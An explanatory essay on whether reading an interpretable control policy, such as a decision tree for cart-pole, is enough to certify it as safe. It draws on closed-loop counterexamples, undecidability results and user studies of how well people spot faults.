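# Can interpretability alone certify that a learned control policy is safe?

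## What is being certified, and what does an interpretable policy show?

A control policy is a rule that maps the state of a machine or process to the action it takes next. A thermostat's policy might be to switch the heating on below 19 degrees. For harder tasks, such as steering a car or making a robot walk, researchers often let a computer find the rule by training. The result is usually a neural network, a formula with at least thousands of numerical parameters, whose workings nobody can follow by eye. One line of research therefore produces interpretable policies that a person can read directly, such as small decision trees, short programs and simple formulas. Researchers often add that a reviewer can check such a policy for safety. Whether reading the policy is enough for that depends on exactly what the reviewer reads and what is being certified.

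### A pole on a cart

The standard small example is the cart-pole. A cart with a pole hinged on top runs along a straight track, and the policy must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In a typical set-up, from *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), each run starts with all four numbers at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, and it ends in failure when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre.

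Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The training program runs a policy, records the reward for its actions (in cart-pole, one point for every time step the pole stays up), and adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train decision trees. A decision tree is a set of yes/no comparisons. The policy starts at the top, follows the branch that fits, and takes the action written in the leaf it reaches. They found that four leaves, and so three comparisons, were enough for a near-optimal score on cart-pole. The tree below follows the logic they describe. Its thresholds are round numbers for illustration, with angles in radians and negative values meaning left.

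```
Is the pole's angular velocity below 0?
├─ yes (turning left):   is the pole's angle below 0.02?
│                        ├─ yes: push left
│                        └─ no:  push right
└─ no (turning right):   is the pole's angle below -0.02?
                         ├─ yes: push left
                         └─ no:  push right
```

Suppose the pole leans to the right by 0.05 and is turning left at 0.4, back towards the vertical. The angular velocity is below 0, so the upper branch applies. The angle is not below 0.02, so the action is "push right". The cart slides to the right under the pole, which speeds up the pole's return. Once the lean has shrunk to 0.01, with the pole still turning left, the angle is below 0.02 and the tree gives "push left", which brakes the pole as it nears the vertical. *CDT* (2020) gives the same idea as a known rule of thumb in a single formula: push left if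 a weighted pole angle plus the angular velocity is below zero, otherwise push right. Neither the tree nor the formula uses the cart's position or velocity.

The two pushes in this example belong together, because the push to the right produced the state in which the tree then pushed left. The policy and the system it controls, taken together, form a closed loop. If s is the state, π the policy and f the law by which the system moves, each step of the loop is

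sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)).

The tree describes only the policy π. It does not contain the law f, which depends on the cart, the pole and gravity.

### Readable policies, surrogates and explanations

In Vos and Verwer's work, the tree is the policy and alone determines each action. Other policies of this kind take different forms. *BASIL* (2025) reports a cart-pole policy with one rule and two conditions that reached the maximum score of 500 in its test episodes, and compares it with a neural network with more than 30,000 parameters. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, had a language model write and rewrite short Python programs and kept those that scored well in simulation. Their best program for swinging up a pendulum has one condition. Within half a radian of upright, it computes the torque from a simple weighted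 formula. Otherwise, it pushes in the direction of the swing.

A surrogate is a readable model trained to imitate another policy, its teacher, which is usually a neural network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) sets out the best-known procedure, VIPER. It runs the network, records the action it takes in each state, and fits a decision tree to those records. It then runs the tree, looks up what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, and fits again, giving more weight to states in which a wrong action would greatly reduce the total reward. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the network.

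A tree's score is a poor measure of how closely it copies its teacher. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) reports a cart-pole tree that averaged 488 points where its teacher averaged 500. On a simulated moon landing, the tree scored 233 and its teacher 149, so the two must have acted differently somewhere, even though the difference raised the score. It also matters how the surrogate is used. Bastani and colleagues replaced the network with the tree, but others might leave the network in control and use the tree only to describe it.

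An after-the-fact explanation covers less than either. It accompanies a single decision of a model that stays unreadable. One example is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two such maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The map shows which parts of the image mattered, but not how the network used them.

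Interpretability is harder to define. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, find no agreed definition for policies, but they find agreement that it includes simulatability, a person's ability to work out by hand which action the policy takes in a given state. The term comes from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, who asks that a person be able to step through every calculation "in reasonable time". He notes that one can measure either the size of the whole model or the work needed for one output. An evenly branching tree with 1,024 leaves, the size at which Ringer and Tokic begin their pruning, contains 1,023 comparisons, but each decision uses only ten of them. A person could therefore trace one action within a minute without understanding the tree as a whole. Lipton concludes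 that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Kohler and colleagues measure both halves without human subjects. They rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step code, then record how long it takes to compute one action and the size of the code in bytes. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) tested people directly. In one item of its questionnaire, participants see a cart-pole tree and must give the action for a pole velocity of 0.1, a pole angle of −0.2 and a cart position of 0.3. In others, they must say whether the tree satisfies a stated property or whether it treats left and right alike. Only the item about the action tests simulatability in the strict sense, because the others require a judgement about the tree as a whole.

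### The parts of a safety claim

Researchers usually report a policy's performance as an average score, which doesn't measure safety. On cart-pole, Vos and Verwer's trees averaged 493.75 points out of 500. The missing 6.25 points per run could mean that one run in forty failed halfway through, or that every run failed a few steps before the end. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) argues that on real machines, respecting safety limits can matter much more than the score, and recommends counting violations of each limit separately.

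A safety claim is a claim that a given policy will stay out of specified unsafe states, under specified conditions and for a specified time. It has six parts, all of which appear in the claim Bastani and colleagues wrote for a controller that has to drive a cart to the right without letting its pole fall.

| Part | What it settles | Cart-pole claim of Bastani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which rule acts | A decision tree |
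| Model of the environment | How the state changes after each action | A linear approximation, accurate while the pole's lean is small |
| Starting states | Where a run may begin | All four state numbers between −0.05 and 0.05 |
| Unsafe states | What must not happen | The pole leaning further than a set limit |
| Time horizon | How long the claim lasts | Ten time steps |
| Tolerated probability, with its confidence | How often failure is acceptable, and how strong the evidence for that rate is | No failures, from any permitted start |

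The strict form of the claim is that for every starting state s₀ in S₀ and every time t up to the horizon T, the state sₜ lies outside the set of unsafe states U. The weaker form is that the probability of a run entering U before T is at most p. Anyone who estimates p from test runs has to add a confidence level, which is easy to confuse with p but describes the testing rather than the closed loop. At 95 percent confidence, a tester who repeated the whole procedure many times would report too low a bound at most one time in twenty.

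Two claims about "the cart-pole" can differ in any of these parts. Bastani and colleagues put no limit on where the cart ends up, whereas *In Search of Trees* (2024) requires the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright. Bastani and colleagues first wrote their claim for an unlimited time, then cut it to ten steps to make the check feasible. That is a fiftieth of the 500 steps needed for the usual maximum score. On real equipment, the unsafe states may depend on limits that nobody has written down, such as temperatures, contact forces or a minimum battery charge. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that operators often take such limits for granted.

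Verification checks whether the policy satisfies the claim as written, which here means checking whether the pole stays within the limit for the given model and starting states. For small trees, a computer can sometimes prove whether it does. Validation checks whether the claim suits the real machine and its use, for instance whether the linear model describes the actual cart and whether 12 degrees is the right limit. In certification, a responsible party, such as a regulator or a manufacturer's safety board, decides to accept the claim based on recorded evidence and is accountable for that decision.

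Writers on interpretable policies use "verify" more loosely. Bastani and colleagues use it to mean a mathematical proof, while Ringer and Tokic recommend their pruned trees for critical settings that need "human verification", by which they mean a person looking at the tree.

### The case for reading

Rudin makes the most influential argument for models that people can read, though she writes about prediction in courts, hospitals and electricity networks rather than control. Interpretable models, she writes, "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". She argues that a separate explanation of an unreadable model cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in the other 10 percent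 of cases, with no indication of which ones. Anyone looking for faults must then troubleshoot two models instead of one.

Rudin adds that a transparent model has a practical benefit, because readers can see what it leaves out. American judges who use COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, may not know that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. With a transparent model, they would see the omission. Anyone reading the cart-pole tree can likewise see within seconds that it ignores the cart's position. Rudin also argues that a model can be readable without being less accurate. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about their origin, and correcting those improved the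 predictions significantly.

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, extend the argument to moving machines. Their interpretable continuous control trees end in small linear formulas instead of fixed actions, so a tree can output a steering angle or an acceleration. The trees matched or beat the alternatives in six simulated tasks, by up to 33 percent in driving scenarios, with between 300 and 600 times fewer parameters than neural networks. Paleja and colleagues claim that end-users can "directly inspect the decision-making policy" and that developers can "verify the policy for safety guarantees". They name insurers, police, developers and passengers among those who would benefit from seeing how a car's decisions are made. They reject explanations of single decisions as insufficient for avoiding collisions, and surrogates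 because they only approximate the network they describe. The 34 people in their user study rated the trees easier to simulate and quicker to validate than neural networks.

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest statement of the benefits of policies written as programs. Its system, LEAPS, writes small programs with loops and conditions for a simulated robot on a grid. The paper lists three benefits: people can trust a program because they can read it, they can contest a particular action because the program's run shows the reasoning behind it, and they gain safety because readable programs allow "diagnosing issues earlier (i.e. before execution)". As evidence, it reports a study in which non-experts repaired programs that performed poorly on three tasks. Three edits raised the average reward by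 97.1 percent and five edits by 125 percent. This is good evidence that people can find and fix faults in such programs, but the faults were ones that lowered a score, and the participants already knew that the programs were performing badly.

Newer work makes similar claims more briefly. Bosio and Mueller call the components of their controllers "easily verifiable at runtime", and their standard for interpretability is stricter than most, since it requires that an engineer be able to change a policy with a clear understanding of the consequences. Ringer and Tokic call interpreting a policy "a prerequisite for trustworthiness". They prune trees, testing after each cut that the score holds, and one cut reduced a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six. They measure interpretability by counting leaves, but concede that only studies with people could show whether that count tracks understanding.

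### The argument in four premises

None of these papers claims that reading alone can certify a policy. Rudin's argument is about accountability and troubleshooting, and both Paleja and colleagues and Bastani and colleagues want a mathematical check as well. But it is easy to infer "a reviewer can accept this policy as safe" from "a reviewer can read this policy", and phrases such as "diagnosing issues before execution" come close to implying it. Making that inference with no other evidence requires four premises.

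1. From the rules, a reviewer can work out the behaviour. Behaviour here means whole runs of the closed loop. Simulatability delivers one push for one state of the cart-pole, and the premise extends this to where cart and pole will be hundreds of pushes later.
2. A reviewer who can work out the behaviour will notice danger in it. Trivedi and colleagues' point about safety relies on this, since a fault that is visible in a program helps only if the person reading recognises it as a fault.
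3. What the reviewer read is what acts. If the tree itself drives the cart, the premise concerns the software and hardware that carry out its decisions. If the tree is a surrogate and the network stays in control, it also concerns every state in which the two choose differently.
4. The conditions the reviewer considers include those the machine will meet in use. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list what real systems add to simulated ones: delays in sensors and motors, wear that no instrument reports, pumps that lose efficiency over the years.

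A reviewer who reads a policy carefully and finds nothing wrong has good reason to accept the safety claim if all four hold, but may be approving a dangerous policy if any one of them fails.

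## Does knowing every rule of a policy reveal what it will do over time?

The cart-pole tree does not use the cart's position, and we cannot tell from the tree alone whether the cart will roll off the end of its track within 500 steps. That depends just as much on the law of motion f, which determines how far each push moves the cart and how fast the pole tips.

Simulatability concerns a person's understanding of a policy's decisions, meaning which action it takes in a given state and why. A safety claim is about the policy's consequences, meaning where the closed loop will be after many such actions, from every permitted start. Two systems small enough to work out by hand show how well a person can understand the decisions without understanding the consequences.

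### The same rule with a late measurement

Let x be a robot's distance in metres from a line on the floor, with negative values on the left. At each step the policy chooses a correction u, and the robot moves by exactly that amount:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t).

The policy is u(t) = −1.5x(t), which moves the robot back by 1.5 times the measured error. Substituting this policy into the law of motion gives x(t+1) = −0.5x(t). The robot overshoots the line at every step, but each overshoot is half the size of the previous error.

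Now suppose that each measurement reaches the policy one step late. The policy still multiplies the latest measurement by −1.5, but that measurement describes where the robot was a step ago. The closed loop becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.5x(t−1).

The table gives the first seven states from x = 1. In the delayed case the robot stays put for the first step, because no measurement has arrived yet.

| Step | Measurement on time | Measurement one step late |
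|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.063 | −1.25 |
| 5 | −0.031 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 3.625 |

To see whether the swings keep growing, we can substitute x(t) = zᵗ into the delayed equation and divide by zᵗ⁻¹, which gives the characteristic equation z² − z + 1.5 = 0. Its roots are 0.5 ± 1.118i. The imaginary part makes the robot swing from side to side, and the modulus of the roots, √1.5 or about 1.22, is the factor by which the swings grow per step. Over twenty steps, they grow by a factor of about 58. *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 1997) gives the general test that a linear closed loop returns to zero from every start exactly when all its eigenvalues have a modulus below one. Here, the eigenvalues are the two roots above.

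The same algebra works for any correction factor k in place of 1.5. The robot settles on the line for every k between 0 and 2 when measurements are punctual, but only for k between 0 and 1 when they are delayed. Without the delay, k = 1 is ideal because it brings the robot to the line in a single step. With the delay, the same value makes the robot repeat the positions 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever.

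Someone who knows exactly what this rule is and how the robot moves, but doesn't know about the delay, would still approve k = 1.5. The rule is a single multiplication, so writing it more simply would not help. Such delays are common, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list them among the ways real systems differ from simulated ones.

### Two safe laws that make an unsafe tree

A tree can also be dangerous even when all its leaves are safe. The best-known example comes from Branicky's *Studies in Hybrid Systems* (1995). The numbers below are from the TU Delft course slides *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, which use a version that follows the same paths ten times faster.

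We can write the example as a policy for a machine with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, which should both go to zero. The rate of change of x₁ is −x₁ + u₁ and that of x₂ is −x₂ + u₂, where the policy sets u₁ and u₂. Without control (u₁ = u₂ = 0), both variables go to zero by themselves. The policy chooses between two control laws, named here after the shape of the path each one produces.

```
Is x₁ below 0?
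├─ yes: is x₂ below 0?
│       ├─ yes: wide law
│       └─ no:  tall law
└─ no:  is x₂ below 0?
        ├─ yes: tall law
        └─ no:  wide law

tall law: u₁ = 10x₂,   u₂ = −100x₁
wide law: u₁ = 100x₂,  u₂ = −10x₁
```

Including the machine's own decay, the closed-loop matrix is [−1, 10; −100, −1] under the tall law and [−1, 100; −10, −1] under the wide law, where semicolons separate rows. Both matrices have eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i. The real part is negative, which means decay in continuous time. Under either law alone, the state circles clockwise around zero on an ellipse that shrinks by 18 percent with each full turn. The ellipse is about three times as tall as it is wide under the tall law, and about three times as wide as it is tall under the wide law.

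Suppose the state starts at (0, 1), where the tree selects the wide law. The solution is

x₁ = √10 · e⁻ᵗ sin(ωt), x₂ = e⁻ᵗ cos(ωt), with ω = √1000 ≈ 31.6.

After a quarter turn, which takes about 0.05 units of time, the sine has reached 1 and decay has reduced the amplitude by 5 percent. The state is now (3.01, 0). It then enters the quadrant where the tall law applies, which stretches the path vertically by the same factor and takes the state to (0, −9.05). The wide law then applies again, and the pattern repeats. The table gives the distance from zero after each quarter turn.

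| Quarter turns | Wide law alone | The tree | The tree with its laws swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.01 | 3.01 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 9.05 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 27.2 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.820 | 82.0 | 0.008 |

Under either law alone, the state moves away from zero for a quarter turn and back toward it during the next. The tree switches laws at the end of every outward stretch, so the state keeps moving away and is 82 times as far from zero after one turn. A reviewer who checked each leaf separately would find two stable laws and approve the tree.

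The last column swaps the quadrants in which the two laws apply, and the state shrinks to zero. Branicky points out that this swapped version is stable. He also shows that the system is stable if a single straight line through zero divides the plane, with one law on each side. Half a turn under either law shrinks the state by about 9 percent, wherever the half turn begins. So a tree with the same two leaves can be safe or unsafe, depending on where its comparisons put them.

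Checking each leaf separately can also lead a reviewer to reject a stable policy because it has an unstable leaf. *Construction of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Systems using Meshfree Collocation* (2026) includes an example with two linear laws that are each unstable alone. When they are assigned to alternate quadrants, every run converges to the resting point.

In some cases, stable leaves do guarantee a stable whole. *Instability in the simplest class of continuous switched linear systems* cites a proof that a closed loop with two state variables and two regions is always stable if each region's law is stable, the two laws agree along the dividing line, and the resting point lies on that line. The proof doesn't cover Branicky's tree, which has four regions and laws that disagree at the borders. The proof is useful to a reviewer, but applying it requires a model of the machine because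 its conditions are about the closed loop.

### How fast the possible runs multiply

In both examples, following one or two kinds of run gave the answer, but most policies allow far more. The policy uses one leaf of the tree at each step, so a tree with L leaves allows up to Lᵀ sequences of leaves in T steps. For the four-leaf cart-pole tree, that is up to about a million sequences in ten steps. If we count only sequences of left and right pushes, there are up to 1,024 in ten steps and about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ in 500.

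Most of these never occur. From the permitted starts, the cart-pole may follow only a small fraction of them, but the reader does not know which ones, and a short policy does not guarantee that there are few. Blondel and Tsitsiklis construct a closed loop with a single comparison in which all of them occur. Its state has three parts:

- v, a number that starts at 1 and halves at every step;
- y, a number that starts anywhere between −1 and 1, and moves down by v/2 if it is zero or more and up by v/2 if it is negative;
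- z, a list of numbers, which the system multiplies by one matrix if y is zero or more and by another if y is negative.

The rule for y is simple to apply, yet some starting value of y produces every possible sequence of the two matrices, whatever its length. After ten steps there are 1,024 possible sequences, each produced by its own interval of starting values about 0.002 wide. After thirty steps there are more than a billion, and simulating a hundred evenly spaced starting values would show at most a hundred of them.

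Whether z shrinks to zero from every start therefore depends on whether products of the two matrices shrink to zero in every possible order. Checking only repeating patterns, such as one matrix twice and then the other once, may not be enough. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) describes a system that switches between linear laws in continuous time and is stable under every repeating pattern but not under arbitrary switching.

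### What no general method can decide

For closed loops made of linear pieces, each of which may include a constant term, mathematicians have worked out fairly precisely where a method can exist that avoids following the runs. Some results show that a problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Others show that a problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

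Blondel and Tsitsiklis prove that stability is NP-hard to decide for a closed loop with one linear law on each side of a single dividing plane. This includes a linear machine whose controller makes one comparison and then applies one of two linear formulas. Such a controller is a decision tree with two leaves, about as readable as a policy can be. Given a formula in true/false variables, the proof builds two matrices of zeros and ones and a switching rule such that the loop is unstable exactly when some assignment of the variables makes the formula true. A fast test for stability would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether any such formula can be made true. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If they are right, the running time of every correct stability test must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the system's description.

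The difficulty in this proof comes from the number of state variables. A formula with 20 variables and 50 clauses leads to a state of 1,093 numbers. A cart-pole's state has only four, so the theorem is no reason to expect trouble there. The theorem also doesn't favor readable policies as such, because it applies equally to recurrent neural networks with a single nonlinear unit.

In 1997 it was unknown whether any algorithm could decide if all products of two matrices shrink to zero. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved a closely related result in a 2000 follow-up, *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*. They showed that no algorithm can decide for every pair of matrices whether the products stay within some bound, and that none can decide stability for every system in a simple class of switching systems.

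With more regions, undecidability begins at two or three state variables. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) sets out the known results on stability. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) and *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (2016) cover reachability, which is whether a run from a given start ever reaches a given state. Reachability is closer to safety, since to claim safety is to claim that no run reaches an unsafe state.

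| Question | Closed loop | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do all runs go to zero? | Two linear laws, one dividing plane, any number of state variables | NP-hard |
| Do all runs go to zero? | Linear pieces, jumps allowed at the borders, two state variables | Undecidable |
| Do all runs go to zero? | Linear pieces that meet at the borders, three state variables | Undecidable |
| Does a run reach a given state? | Linear pieces, two state variables | Undecidable |
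| Does a run reach a given state? | Linear pieces on two intervals, one state variable | Open |
| Does a run reach a given state within a fixed time? | Linear pieces | Decidable |

The undecidability proofs for reachability simulate a computer within the closed loop. The digits of the state variables hold the computer's memory, and each region carries out one instruction. The run then reaches a certain state exactly when the simulated program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether every program stops. Fremont (2013), in *The Reachability Problem for Affine Functions on the Integers*, notes that the proofs depend on two coordinates that influence each other, which helps explain why the single-variable case is still open.

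This affects policies only if a controller can produce the difficult maps, and a controller may always produce a closed loop with linear pieces without ever producing those. For that reason, *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* needed a new construction for model predictive control, a common industrial method in which the controller repeatedly plans ahead and carries out only the first action of each plan. The argument for trees is shorter. Suppose the robot's law of motion is still x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), but x and u are now lists of two or three numbers. If φ is any of the difficult maps, a tree that outputs u = φ(x) − x turns the closed loop into φ. The tree's comparisons and leaves use linear formulas that are each easy to read.

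These theorems assume exact arithmetic and unlimited time, and Blondel and Tsitsiklis point out that building an arbitrary computer in this way requires having no advance limit on the number of regions. By contrast, a simulation that stores four state variables in 32 bits each has at most 2¹²⁸ states, so an exhaustive search would end in principle, but about 3 × 10³⁸ states are too many to check in practice. Above all, the theorems are about methods that must work for every policy in a class, and a reviewer can often still settle the question for one particular policy.

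*Automatic Synthesis of Piecewise Linear Quadratic Invariants for Programs* (2014) tested a tool that tries to prove automatically that a system's state stays bounded. It generated about a thousand random systems with at most four regions and four state variables, small enough for a person to write out on half a page. It chose small coefficients and made each region's law stable. The tool found a proof for about 300 of the systems. The other 700 or so may include both unstable systems and stable ones for which the tool found no proof, so the result doesn't show what share of the systems were safe.

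### Reading the policy together with a model

An obvious objection is that any competent engineer would read the policy together with a model of the plant (the machine or process under control) and then calculate what happens. For the robot with the late measurement, that calculation takes one line once the model includes the delay. For Branicky's tree, it only requires following the system through a quarter turn.

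Over a fixed number of steps, a computer can do the same for larger policies. Each sequence of leaves corresponds to a set of linear inequalities on the starting state, and a standard solver can check whether any permitted start satisfies them and leads to an unsafe state. There are finitely many sequences, so the check always ends. Bastani and colleagues applied such a check to a toy version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. Their method also gives a guarantee for unlimited time. It checks that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, and if so, the same result applies again after each return.

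Researchers have also successfully analyzed larger, practical systems. Branicky studied an aircraft controller that switches between two conventional control laws, one that follows the pilot's command and one that holds the angle of attack at a limit. Engineers had previously tested the stability of such systems only by extensive simulation, but he proved it for a realistic set of cases.

This reply is correct, so the complexity results do not make safety unknowable. But the evidence for safety then comes from the model and the calculation as well as from the policy. A readable policy still helps, because a tree with few leaves gives the solver fewer cases to check. However, a reviewer cannot settle whether the policy is safe just by reading it, and the calculation can give the wrong answer if the model is inaccurate. If the robot's model omits the delay, for example, there is a valid proof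 that k = 1.5 is stable in the model, but the real robot swings further and further from the line.

The Pong results show the same dependence on the plant. Bastani and colleagues checked the tree on the toy game and found a starting position from which the tree loses. They showed that making the paddle slightly longer would remove the problem, which changes the plant but none of the policy's rules.

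They also trained a tree with fewer than 1,000 nodes for the original Atari version of Pong, and it played perfectly in their tests. They could not prove that it never loses, because they had no equations for how the game moves. They could verify that small changes in the input do not change the tree's action, a property called robustness, because it depends only on the tree.

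## How well do people spot danger in a model they can read?

According to the second premise, a reviewer will notice any danger if they have a readable policy, an accurate model of the machine, and enough time to work out what the two do together. Researchers can test this by giving people a readable model with a known fault and counting how many find it. In two recent experiments on tree policies, participants had the easier task of working out a single action.

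### Working out one action

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) trained neural networks to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They fitted a decision tree to one of the networks and gave the tree to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. In each of four trials, participants saw a game state and had to infer the tree's action. Qian and Zhao recorded the answers and response times, and at the end participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used the same design with 50 participants. Both teams concluded that people can understand such trees.

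Each answer takes only a few comparisons. In an example from Qian and Zhao, feature 12 of the state is 8,494, below the tree's first threshold of 14,173. Feature 4 is 531, below 2,305, and feature 2 is 5,753, below 6,695. These comparisons lead to a leaf that gives action 7, so a participant who answers 7 is right. But the participant cannot tell from the tree whether action 7 steers Ms. Pac-Man into a ghost, because a neural network computes the features from the screen image and, as Qian and Zhao concede, the features have no explicit meaning.

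Meaningful features would help readers spot danger. Qian and colleagues also built trees for a simulated moon landing, where the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle. One branch fires the main engine when the craft is falling and not rotating too fast in one direction, and a reader can see at once that this slows the fall. The tree alone does not show whether it slows the fall enough. The participants saw only the Ms. Pac-Man tree.

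Both experiments therefore test simulatability. The experimenter picks the state, and the rules contain the answer, whereas a safety reviewer must choose which states to examine and recognise a bad outcome. So even perfect accuracy in these experiments would be weak evidence for the second premise.

The two experiments may not be independent either. *ReShap* lists the values used in its four questions, which cover only features 2, 4 and 12 and are mostly in the thousands. These values fit the tree in the earlier paper. The tree printed in *ReShap* starts by comparing feature 13 with 0.81, so nobody could follow it using the values given. The larger study probably used the older tree, and some people may have taken part in both studies. Each study also tested one tree in one game, with no group reading another kind of model, so neither can show that people understand trees better than other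 kinds of model.

### Judging every plan the rules allow

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 participants a task much closer to a reviewer's. Each case was a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents that never move. Participants saw the starting board and a set of rules for blue's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win.

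The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements about time, such as "always between steps 0 and 20" or "at some point before step 10". Participants chose between three answers:

- the rules are valid, because every plan that obeys them wins;
- they are invalid, because no plan can obey them;
- they are invalid, because a plan can obey them and still lose.

In an invented example, the rules tell blue to reach the flag within ten steps and be home by step 25. Many plans obey these rules and win. But no rule tells blue to avoid the red agent next to the flag, so a plan that runs straight into that agent also obeys them. The third answer is therefore correct, and the participant can only find it by noticing that a rule is missing.

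These rules leave several plans open, whereas a learned policy in the form of a decision tree fixes one action for each state. Still, the two tasks have the same logical form. A participant had to consider every plan the rules permitted, and a reviewer of a policy has to consider every run from every permitted start. In both tasks, one failure is enough to show that the rules or policy are unsafe, while one success proves very little.

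Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50 percent. This comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, since they could correctly reject a set of rules and still lose the point by giving the wrong reason. Guessing at random among the three answers would have averaged about 33 percent.

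Participants did worst on the cases that matter most in a safety review, those where the rules allowed blue to lose. They judged these cases wrongly more often than not, although they were usually right when the rules were valid. Siu and colleagues measure the gap between correct and wrong answers with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data, for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large. It was 1.12 in favour of wrong answers for rules that allowed a loss and 0.82 in favour of correct answers for valid rules.

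Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest two causes. People take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid the effort. They may also stop searching once they find one winning plan. A reviewer who traces a policy from a typical starting state, sees it succeed and approves it would make the same mistake.

Participants saw rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and the format did not significantly predict whether they answered correctly. Neither did complexity, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex rules. With 62 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But shortening rules and presenting them as trees are the usual ways of making a policy more interpretable, and any benefit from either was too small to detect in this experiment.

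Participants preferred the English text, and several said it was important to have the meaning of the symbols spelled out, but they were no more accurate with it. This is a reason for caution about the favourable ratings that tree policies received in the user study by Paleja and colleagues, since how easy a format feels is a poor guide to how many faults people find in it.

Siu and colleagues also checked how often researchers test the claim that people can interpret temporal logic. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with interpretability, explainability or transparency, and found 25 that made the claim. Three cited social science research in support of their approach, but none built that research into an algorithm. None of the 25 tested whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the results.

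### Trained readers

Most participants in the capture-the-flag study were members of the public, so it is fair to object that the professionals who certify aircraft controllers would do better. Siu and colleagues anticipated this and recruited from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic and mathematics to specify and check software. They counted 13 of the 62 participants as familiar with the field. They had lowered some people's self-ratings after reading their explanations, because a few had mistaken everyday arithmetic for formal logic.

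More familiar participants tended to score higher. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28, which is statistically significant but leaves most of the variation unexplained, and scores varied widely even among familiar participants. The two groups gave the three answers in similar proportions, with no statistically significant differences.

More worrying, the trained participants were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Untrained participants were only 0.12 standard deviations more confident when they were right. If experts are as sure of their mistakes as of their correct answers, a safety board that sends only their doubtful cases to a second reviewer will miss many of the cases that need another look.

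Siu and colleagues summarise other experiments in which trained readers were better at reading notation than at reasoning with it. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer tested students in a course on Z, a logical language for specifying what a program must do. The students were right 89 percent of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79 percent about logical implications, and 63 percent about operations that the specification left incomplete, which are the closest of the three to a missing safety rule.

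In the 1990s, Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in the formal specification language Z often used the same reasoning shortcuts that people use with everyday language. One is matching bias, the tendency to treat a case as relevant because it uses the same words as the rule. Given the rule "if the valve is open, the pump is off", a reader might think a closed valve with the pump off is relevant, though the rule doesn't restrict the pump when the valve is closed. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

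Vinter and colleagues also found that when specifications described real-world things, people reasoned from what they knew of those things. The anonymous features in the Ms. Pac-Man tree make danger hard to see because they mean nothing to the reader. Names such as "pump" and "valve" let an engineer recognise danger, but they can also lead the engineer to assume that the policy treats the pump as a sensible person would.

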